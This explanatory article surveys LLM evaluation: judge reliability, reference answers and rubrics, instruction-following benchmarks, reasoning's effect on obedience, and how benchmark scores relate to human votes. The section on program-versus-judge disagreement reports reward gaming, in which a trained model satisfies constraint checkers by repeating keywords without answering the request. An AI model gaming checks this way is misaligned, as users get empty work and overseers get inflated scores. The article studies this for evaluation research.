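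On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) and 32% of the meaningful ones (a sensitivity of 0.319). They were therefore responding to meaning, but they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. They noticed wider scope more often than greater strength (sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262). They most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may", which they caught 21% of the time.

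Individual judges' scores ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven judges were small, cheap models, and the study didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only judge that was also tested in the 2026 audit, where it chose the right answer on 83% of the JudgeBench pairs. But it missed 44% of the edits in this study, so finding a wrong answer and noticing an overstated claim seem to be different skills.

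The sensitivity figure also depends on the cut-off. A looser cut-off would catch more of the meaningful edits, but it would also count more changed verdicts after harmless ones. Some judges may have detected an edit but changed their grade too little to reach the cut-off. Overclaiming is only one kind of error, so a sensitivity of 0.319 shouldn't be read as the rate at which LLM judges detect mistakes in general. The paper's abstract also states that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the researchers never ran an experiment to test this.

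### When appearance predicts the right verdict

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a set of human votes or known right answers. If the preferred answers in that set also tend to look different from the others, a judge can agree with most of the labels without evaluating the content.

Chen and colleagues tested whether appearance alone could predict which of two answers was preferred. They trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. On four public sets, the classifiers picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was on MT-Bench's human votes.

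Validating a judge by its overall agreement with preference labels can hide a bias toward longer answers. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 67 of 100 pairs. Judge A always chooses the longer answer, while Judge B ignores length and identifies the preferred answer two thirds of the time. Both agree with about 67 of the labels. But on the 33 pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred, A gets none right and B gets about 22. A developer can find this difference by reporting the results for those pairs separately.

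LLM judges do better than the classifiers. In the 2026 audit, they agreed with 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's votes, excluding ties, so appearance can't explain all of their agreement. But it does leave less room for a judge to show understanding. Two people agree on about 81% of such votes, which is 31 points above guessing but only about 14 above the best classifier. Some of what the classifiers picked up may also be a real human preference for longer answers rather than a fault in the data.

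Trying to balance a test set by hand can create a new clue. RewardBench, a test set for judges and for the reward models used in training, was designed to prevent judges from scoring well by choosing the longer answer, but a rule that always chooses the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench came closest to removing such clues. It presents its answers at three levels of style and compares them in every combination, and the classifiers reached only 54.7% on it.

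### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that can't solve a problem can be given the answer. With some prompts, such as Arena-Hard's, the judge first writes its own reference answer, which helps only if it can solve the problem. On ten of MT-Bench's mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written beforehand. On JudgeBench, whose questions GPT-4o could answer only some of the time, Arena-Hard's prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by just six points.

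For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) put together 160 finance questions with reference answers by human experts, and corrected the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench. They found that a judge's ability to answer a question itself significantly affected how well its verdicts on that question matched people's. An expert's reference can supply the missing knowledge, but an incorrect reference will lead the judge to reject good answers. The judge and the human markers also need to agree on what counts as correct. The markers in *No Free Labels* could choose "not sure", and they did so even for some answers to a textbook question about two kinds of pension plan.

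How many errors an LLM judge makes depends mostly on the type of answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a judge to compare short factual answers with an answer key. A person who checked samples agreed with 98% to 100% of the judge's labels, depending on the question format. With so few errors, such a benchmark works almost like one marked by a program.

Longer answers are harder to mark, even with a reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human markers on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers.

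| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marked it correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge marked it incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, and almost all of its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted. GPT-4o scored 72.0% according to the people but 62.1% according to the judge. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the reference. If the judge were equally strict with every model, the ranking would not change, but a model that writes brief answers would probably lose more points than one that writes detailed ones.

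In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), judges also had trouble telling incomplete answers from correct ones. A person and an LLM judge each labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, using the same references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the person on 84% of the answers when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same label, and on 69% when they counted as different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 84% and 54%. A judge can check an answer's facts against a reference, but somebody still has to decide how much the answer may leave out, so a benchmark of long answers remains partly subjective.

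Comparisons with experts can make LLM judges look better than they are. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the experts' final verdict on 89.4% of free-form answers, while two experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. *QuArch* calls these rates comparable, but the second doesn't measure how often an expert matched the final verdict. When two experts disagreed, a third decided, so one of the first two still matched the verdict. On average, an expert therefore matched it about 95.5% of the time. The judge disagreed with the verdict more than twice as often as an expert did, although this comparison favours the experts somewhat because their own votes helped decide the verdict.

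### Giving the judge a rubric

Many tasks, such as building a financial model or giving medical advice, have no single right answer to serve as a reference. For these tasks, the judge can use a rubric written by experts, such as HealthBench's. Judging each criterion separately should also weaken the halo effect, particularly if the judge gives each decision in its own reply.

*FrontierFinance* (2026) measured how much a rubric helps an LLM judge grade long financial tasks. Adding the rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. The judge's scores then accounted for about 39% of the variation in the experts' grades, up from about 4%. Part of the gain may come from replacing a weak prompt, since a person without financial expertise wrote the prompt used without the rubric.

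People using the rubric matched the lead expert's scores much more closely than the judge did, with a correlation of 0.965, so vague criteria can't explain most of the judge's remaining error. When people disagreed, it was usually over whether a financial model was easy enough to check and maintain, and rarely over whether its numbers were right. Ease of checking and maintenance is still a matter of opinion, even when a rubric lists it as a criterion.

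In *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics for professional questions, the judges came much closer to human performance. Two experts and several LLM judges marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589, and the judge the researchers chose, o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with them, so it was about as good a marker as a second expert. But the experts still disagreed fairly often, which suggests that a rubric doesn't work like an answer key. Clearer criteria would probably improve the marking on this benchmark more than a better judge would.

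A rubric also covers only the errors its writers thought of. Under the earlier warfarin rubric, a reply that names paracetamol but recommends twice the safe dose would still earn all four points for naming the drug. A general instruction to deduct points for dangerous advice would help only if the judge could recognise the danger from its own knowledge.

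## Is following instructions a different ability from knowing things?

A model can know the right answer and still ignore the format the user asked for. Suppose the patient on warfarin adds, "Answer in under 20 words, with no commas." The reply "Paracetamol is usually the safest choice" follows those instructions, but so does the unsafe reply "Ibuprofen is fine with food", because the instructions restrict only length and punctuation.

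People use "instruction following" for at least three things, and benchmarks with that label don't all measure the same one.

| Meaning | Question about the reply | Usual marker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying checkable constraints | Is it under 20 words, without commas? | A program | IFEval, IFBench |
| Doing what the user meant | Does it name something this patient can safely take? | A judge with a specific question | MultiChallenge |
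| Being judged helpful | Do people or an LLM judge prefer it? | A voter or an LLM judge | Arena, AlpacaEval |

*Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding what a user wants from strictly following the constraints in a prompt.

### Strict and loose marking

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts contains one to three checkable instructions, drawn from 25 types. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as obeying them.

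Even simple checks can go wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for an email of at most 30 words that turns down a party invitation, contains no commas, and ends with the exact phrase "P.S. I do like the cake". The model opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", writes a 17-word message without commas, and adds the postscript with asterisks around its last five words to make them bold. The whole reply is 27 words long.

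| Instruction | Strict | Loose | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | Pass | Pass | – |
| No commas | Fail | Pass | The only comma is in the opening line |
| End with the exact phrase | Fail | Pass | The asterisks break the match |

Strict marking checks the reply as it stands. Loose marking checks eight versions, made by keeping or removing the first line, the last line and the asterisks in every combination, and passes an instruction if any version satisfies it. When each instruction is scored separately, this reply gets one out of three under strict marking and three out of three under loose marking. When the whole prompt is scored, a reply must satisfy every instruction to earn the point, so this one gets zero under strict marking and one under loose marking.

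Loose marking can also pass replies that break a rule. If the email were 33 words long, removing the four-word opening would bring it down to 29, and the program would accept it. Each instruction can also be passed by a different version of the reply, so a reply can get full marks even if no single version follows every instruction.

GPT-4's answers in 2023 scored 76.9% on IFEval when Zhou and colleagues marked whole prompts strictly and 85.4% when they marked single instructions loosely. Two IFEval scores are comparable only if the testers used the same one of its four measures.

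### Constraints that models have not practised

IFEval no longer separates good models from each other. In June 2026, the highest score listed on the tracking site LLM Stats was 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint without learning to obey constraints in general.

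IFBench tests this with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. The underlying requests come from previously unreleased logs of real chats. The constraints cover skills such as counting, copying part of the prompt, or writing two statements for every question. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, including some with only two billion parameters, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

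That gap doesn't prove overfitting, because the researchers also chose constraints for their difficulty. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they added more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training prompts, IFEval scores rose but IFBench scores changed much less. Models also did worse on IFEval when the numbers in training differed from those in the test, for instance when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits below 20. A model that had learned to keep to sentence limits in general should have handled a different number.

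Scores on IFBench have since risen quickly. Grok 4.3 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its Intelligence Index because it no longer distinguished the best models well enough. Part of the rise probably comes from developers training on similar tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on generated pairs of constraints and programs that check them, which improved its IFBench score by 24.7%. The developers kept IFBench out of the training, so the model learned something that carried over to the test. The score doesn't show how far that learning extends beyond this style of constraint.

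MiniMax-M3's results suggest that obeying constraints is partly separate from knowledge and reasoning. It scored within half a point of the lead on IFBench, but on the June index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding and office work, it scored 44 to Claude Fable 5's 60. Training data can also affect the two abilities differently. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a smaller, better set of examples improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set worked best for IFEval.

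### Instructions that last a whole conversation

Someone planning a children's film festival tells a model at the start never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later, the user asks for historical films without repeating the rule. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns in which a model must answer the last message correctly in light of the earlier ones. Of these, 69 test a standing instruction like the film rule. Another 113 test whether the model uses a fact the user mentioned earlier, 41 whether it edits the right version of a document, and 50 whether it stands by its earlier statements when the user contradicts them.

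In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A program can't reliably grade the answer. A search for "nut" would reject a recipe with nutmeg, which is not a nut, and accept one with marzipan, which contains almonds. An answer key wouldn't help much either, because thousands of recipes would be fine.

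LLM judges were also bad at this when they simply read the whole conversation and decided whether the answer passed. They agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. The human raters passed about 23% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be as low as it was, the LLM judges must have passed at least half of the answers that the human raters failed.

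To solve this, a person wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The judge then sees only that question and the final answer, and its agreement with human raters rises to 94%. This works because the person has already done the hard part, noticing that the allergy matters, so the judge's task is close to checking an answer against a key.

Some of the questions still left room for opinion. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that the benchmark's owners revised 54 tasks, about a fifth of the total, partly to remove cases where several answers could reasonably count as correct. They also switched to a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the judge's agreement with people rose by more than five percentage points.

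When *MultiChallenge* came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 41.4%. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, Muse Spark now has 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, and the three share first place because their confidence intervals overlap. The list has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. Returning to an earlier version of a document was still the hardest task in March 2026, when the best model managed it 57.5% of the time.

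### Longer reasoning and obedience

Since about 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, mostly to improve their mathematics and programming. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects instruction-following in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They added one to three checkable constraints to mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions, and gave the resulting 420 prompts to 23 reasoning models. The model that followed instructions best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of the prompts.

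They then trained four small models on mathematics in several ways. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the clearest trade-off.

| Training on mathematics | Prompts with every constraint met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating long solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
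| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models started at 10% or lower and changed by about two points at most. Changes that small could be due to chance on 420 prompts, although nearly all were drops. None of the training rewarded the models for following constraints, so the experiment shows that this ability can decline without such rewards, but it doesn't establish that a model must lose it to get better at mathematics.

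The length of a model's reasoning seems to affect how well it follows instructions. Fu and colleagues took another small model and limited how much it could write during reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint in 19.0% of prompts and averaged 28.7% on mathematics. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. Long reasoning may weaken instruction following by putting a lot of text between the instruction and the answer. When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model had been able to follow many of the constraints it broke. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

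Across the 23 models in Fu and colleagues' study, those that were better at mathematics were usually more obedient too, presumably because their developers had put more work into both. The rank correlation between obedience and mathematics scores, with the latter measured on the same problems without constraints, is about 0.84. This counts against the basic conflict that Fu and colleagues see between intelligence and obedience. Training a single model could still involve a trade-off between the two, but its effect is evidently small compared with the other differences between models.

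A model can also get worse at following instructions without any new training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering IFEval's prompts, and scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers read the answers and found that reasoning helped with requirements such as valid computer formatting or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as a translation when the user had asked for a reply entirely in another language.

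Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning harms instruction following. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning for reasoning lowered a 7B model's IFEval score only from 62.4% to 59.8%. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, and found that errors shifted between types of constraint. On MultiChallenge, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with thinking and 51.2% without it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.2% with maximum thinking and 56.0% with none. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests tasks such as recognising palindromes, thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B's score and sometimes lowered Qwen3.6-27B's.

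Reasoning can even help models follow instructions if the training rewards it. *ImpRIF* (2026) improved instruction following by rewarding models both for meeting constraints and for reasoning correctly about complex instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow constraints. The version that started from the base model and learned to reason first scored 54.1% on IFBench, while the version that started from an already post-trained assistant scored 44.6%. However, models often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models to reason in a particular language or format, and even the best complied less than 25% of the time.

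### When the program and the judge disagree

A program that checks whether an answer follows instructions can pass a useless answer. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts is a question about what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer must have at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and five keywords, one of which must appear at least five times. The trained model's reply only repeats the keywords in bold, without mentioning flower prices.

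The model behaved this way because its reward came only from programs that checked the constraints. The same training affected results on each kind of test differently. Pyatkin and colleagues also tried adding a reward model, which scores how well a reply answers the request as a whole.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded by programs | Rewarded by programs and a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
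| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 | – |

When programs alone supplied the reward, instruction following improved sharply, the LLM-judged AlpacaEval score fell by about a third, and knowledge changed little. This is some of the clearest evidence that instruction following, knowledge, and appeal to an LLM judge are separate. Training with the mixed reward recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but lost more than half of the gain in instruction following.

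An LLM judge can make the opposite mistake and approve an answer that breaks a rule, as the judges of whole MultiChallenge conversations often did. In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from before and after the training, but removed the constraints from the prompts it saw. It gave higher scores to the earlier model, which obeyed fewer constraints. Because GPT-4.1 couldn't see the constraints, its scores show that the trained model answered the rest of the request less well, not that the judge overlooked broken rules.

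Combining the two kinds of marker helps. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model with rewards from both code and an LLM, and the model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the LLM. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, instead changes how IFEval is marked. A reply that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, however many constraints it meets. That rule would give the flower-shop reply zero, though deciding what counts as incoherent can take some judgement.

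Neither kind of mistake makes it subjective whether a reply obeys a constraint. The program correctly found the keywords in the flower-shop reply, but the test checked too little, which is a problem of validity. If a judge accepts a 140-word answer to a prompt with a 100-word limit, anyone can show the judge's mistake by counting the words. Whether a reply does what the user meant is harder to classify. Whether a recipe contains nuts is factual, but somebody first has to decide that the allergy matters to the request, and in less obvious cases people will disagree about what the user wanted.

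Opinion matters most when an instruction conflicts with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can write a good recipe that repeats "the" and "cream", or a strange one that obeys the rule. Which is better depends on whether the user cares more about the recipe or the rule. The researchers checked IFBench samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also means that IFBench does little to test how a model handles such conflicts.

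## Do models that do well on tests also win in judgements?

The model that does better on tests usually also wins in judgements when the two models differ greatly in strength. A large model from this year will beat a small one from two years ago in both tests and votes, so a study that includes many such pairs will find a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks. Objective and subjective scores agree much less about models of similar strength, which are the ones people usually have to choose between.

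### Four sizes of one model

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) reported some of the strongest agreement between test scores and human judgements in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested four versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open assistant from Meta, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

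The researchers ran each version on 160 standard, automatically marked benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject separately. They also paid 2,104 people to compare each version's replies with those of GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. The prompts included requests for a minestrone recipe and for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the user's space.

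Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology were among the best predictors. Most of the benchmarks correlated only weakly with ratings for open question answering and for language assistance, such as rewording a sentence. The versions with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings on safety prompts and on prompts meant to draw out harmful or dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behaviour.

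Four models are too few to show much. There are only 24 ways to order them, so two unrelated rankings will be identical one time in 24 and have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. The study compared 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human rating, which makes 8,800 pairs. Chance alone would give nearly 1,500 of those pairs a correlation that high.

The bigger problem is that the four models differ mainly in size. Any two scores that rise with each step up in size will have a perfect rank correlation, whatever they measure. The 8,800 correlations therefore mostly repeat one finding, that larger Llama 2 models are better at most things.

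Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, and they interpret these as general ability plus narrower factors such as safety. But with only four models in the sample, three dimensions would have appeared whatever the benchmarks measured. A correlation uses only each model's distance from the average, and once three of those distances are known, the fourth follows, so four models can never produce more than three dimensions.

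In a further test, the researchers used the benchmark scores of three versions to predict the human ratings of the fourth, and the predictions were mostly close. For the two middle sizes, this is much like guessing that a 13-billion-parameter model will fall between the 7-billion and 34-billion ones. The researchers caution that the small sample may limit how far the result applies. The result is still useful to a developer who plans to train a larger version of the same model and wants to know whether exam scores and ratings will both rise.

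### Eight leading models

Feuer and colleagues compared eight top-performing models on two objective suites, LiveBench and HELM, and two subjective benchmarks, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. They used the Pearson correlation, which depends on the scores themselves and not only their order. The intervals in the table come from the standard approximation for a sample of eight.

| Pair | Kinds of benchmark | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
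|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Both objective | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | Both subjective | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | One of each | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | One of each | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | One of each | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | One of each | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

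Correlations between benchmarks of the same type average 0.88, while the four between an objective and a subjective benchmark average 0.56. This gap would be expected if the two types measure partly different things. But the uncertainty intervals are too wide to reliably distinguish 0.81 from 0.68. All six correlations also come from the same eight models, so one unusual model could have lowered all four correlations between objective and subjective benchmarks.

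Human votes agreed more closely with the objective suites than did the LLM judge's verdicts on Arena-Hard, even though that benchmark consists mostly of technical problems. If this held in a larger sample, replacing human voters with an LLM judge would make a benchmark's results agree less with those of the objective suites.

Feuer and colleagues also looked at BenchBench, a tool that scores each benchmark by how well it matches a chosen reference group. With objective benchmarks as the reference, the top score was 2.2 and the best subjective benchmark scored 0.69. With subjective benchmarks as the reference, the top score was 1.8 and the best objective benchmark scored 1.4, so at least one objective benchmark matched the subjective group fairly well. The researchers point out that measures of agreement can't show which type of benchmark to trust.

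### Which scores best predict Arena's ranking?

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) made a larger comparison and found much stronger agreement. It compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025. It also averaged each model's rank on each benchmark with its rank on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions such as word limits.

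| Benchmark | What marks the answers | Rank correlation with Arena | After averaging with IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose marking | A program | 0.919 | – |
| GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard's prompts | An LLM judge | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | An LLM judge | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude version | A key made from an LLM judge's verdicts | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| MixEval, hard subset | An answer key | 0.816 | 0.900 |
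| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | An LLM judge | 0.746 | 0.925 |

IFEval costs almost nothing to mark and doesn't measure whether a reply is good, yet it predicted human votes about as well as the best LLM judge did. This is strong evidence against the idea that objective tests have little to do with what people like. It also means that a correlation of 0.9 with Arena isn't enough to show that an LLM-judged benchmark is useful, since IFEval does as well with simple checks such as counting words and searching for commas.

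Averaging another benchmark with IFEval always raised that benchmark's correlation, but the average didn't always beat IFEval alone. Adding MixEval, which uses existing exam questions similar to what real users ask, lowered IFEval's correlation from 0.919 to 0.900. Adding an LLM judge's results usually raised it, so those results seem to reflect something about voters' choices that IFEval misses.

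AlignEval, the benchmark the paper introduces, tests models as judges instead of as writers. Each model chooses between existing answers in 2,671 pairs, and its score depends on how well its choices match those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The answer key is fixed, but it consists of another model's preferences, and the choice of that model affects the ranking. An earlier GPT-4o ranked second when the key came from GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when it came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

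The method works because models that judge answers well also tend to write good ones. Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models in two ways: by how GPT-4o rated their answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, and by how well their own judgements agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 after the researchers dropped the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers switched places. With those comparisons included, the correlation was 0.79.

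The 23 models range from Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the 12 ranked highest on Arena, the published scores correlate with Arena at only 0.50 for IFEval, 0.51 for MixEval and 0.62 for Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues saw a similar drop when LLM judges ranked closely matched models, so a developer comparing two strong models can expect agreement closer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

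Changing how a test is scored can also change how well it predicts votes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models multiple-choice questions from three sets, ranging from school science to graduate subjects, and scored them under several schemes from educational testing. Under "answer until correct", a model that chooses wrongly is told so and tries again. Its score is

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of options and r is the number still left when it picks the right one. With four options, a model earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the last.

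Answer-until-correct scoring generally predicted Arena's ranking best. On the school science questions, with a subset of the models, its correlation with Arena was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for ordinary accuracy. Its advantage was larger for Arena's mathematics and expert prompts than for creative writing. In another version, the model answered once and then decided whether its answer was right, which raised the correlation to 0.89. The researchers take this as a sign that users value models that can correct themselves.

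That explanation is plausible, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.86 is small for a subset of 31 models. On the school science questions, 23 of the 31 scored between 95% and 98%, and the standard error on 1,000 questions is about half a point, so some of their ranks are close to arbitrary. Answer until correct had the highest correlation on all three question sets, though the models and the Arena ranking were largely the same each time. The method also raised the median input per question on the hardest set from about 1,600 tokens to 46,000.

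The lower figure may matter more. Nearly all the models answer school science questions almost perfectly, yet ranking them by ordinary accuracy on those questions still gave roughly the same order as Arena's votes. Few voters can have been choosing between models on their knowledge of school science, so something else must connect the two rankings.

### How factor analysis finds what tests share

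Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For language models, each model takes the place of a person. With two factors, the method assumes that

score on a test = a × factor 1 + b × factor 2 + a part specific to that test

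The numbers a and b are the test's loadings, which measure how strongly its scores depend on each factor. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between all the tests.

Suppose there is only one factor, all scores are on a common scale, and two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on it. The correlation between the tests should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the first test's scores. The other 19% is specific to that test and includes measurement error.

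Researchers name a factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it. A factor they call "reasoning" could equally be the size of the model or its skill at giving answers in the expected format. The number of factors is also partly the researchers' choice. One common rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does, while a stricter one keeps only those that account for more variation than factors calculated from random numbers would.

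### Eight skills and one human ranking

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 post-trained models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which it calls skills. Among the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena rating, but the correlations for individual skills varied widely.

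| Skill | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 |
| Understanding long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Truthful instruction following | 0.25 |
| Precision and faithfulness to a source | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

Entailment here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad understanding and confident recall, undervalue precision and deep reasoning, and penalise the cautious style that goes with avoiding bias.

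The table covers too few models to support such a detailed account of voters' tastes. With 13 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.56 or below about −0.56 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the first two skills and the last one have correlations that strong. The other five could have no relation to Arena's ranking, or a fairly strong one that the sample is too small to show.

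Some of the factors' labels are also doubtful. The models with the highest scores for entailment and bias were Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, all early and fairly weak chatbots. A factor that ranks such models highest will tend to correlate negatively with Arena's ranking, regardless of what voters think of cautious answers. Pythia-Chat-7B, another early chatbot, was one of the two leaders in graduate-level reasoning. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to its scientific training data, but "graduate-level reasoning" probably doesn't describe what the factor measures.

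Formatting may explain part of this. The researchers kept models that gave valid answers to at least half of the sampled questions, so a low score could come from unreadable answers as well as wrong ones. The LLM judge DeepSeek-R1 marked most of the free-form tasks, and any preferences it shares with Arena's voters would raise the correlations for those tasks.

The plain average of all the task scores had a correlation of 0.86 with Arena, higher than the average of the eight skills. The correlation was 0.97 for one task, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. That figure is probably too high, because HotpotQA was the best of 44 tasks, but luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Over the same models, MMLU's correlation with Arena was close to zero. Whether test scores predict votes can therefore depend heavily on the test.

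Two models can also reach the same rating with different strengths. Maimon and colleagues give the example of two models that were practically tied on Arena, at 1322 and 1316, but had quite different scores on the eight skills. Someone who needs accurate summaries of long documents would learn little from the ratings.

### One dominant factor

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found a much simpler structure. It kept 421 configurations from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard, each a single model at one effort setting. The twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, instruction following and four kinds of paid or practical work. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

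All 66 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Under the stricter rule for counting factors, Zhu found only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Some models appear in the sample more than once, at different effort settings, but the dominant factor was even stronger when Zhu kept one configuration per model.

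Most of these benchmarks are objective, so the average of 0.79 mainly shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The exception is GDPval, which covers professional tasks and is included as an Elo rating, a score based on comparing answers. GDPval's results did not diverge from the rest. For the four work benchmarks together, a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores. However, a single rating of professional work is weak evidence of how people vote on stories and relationship advice.

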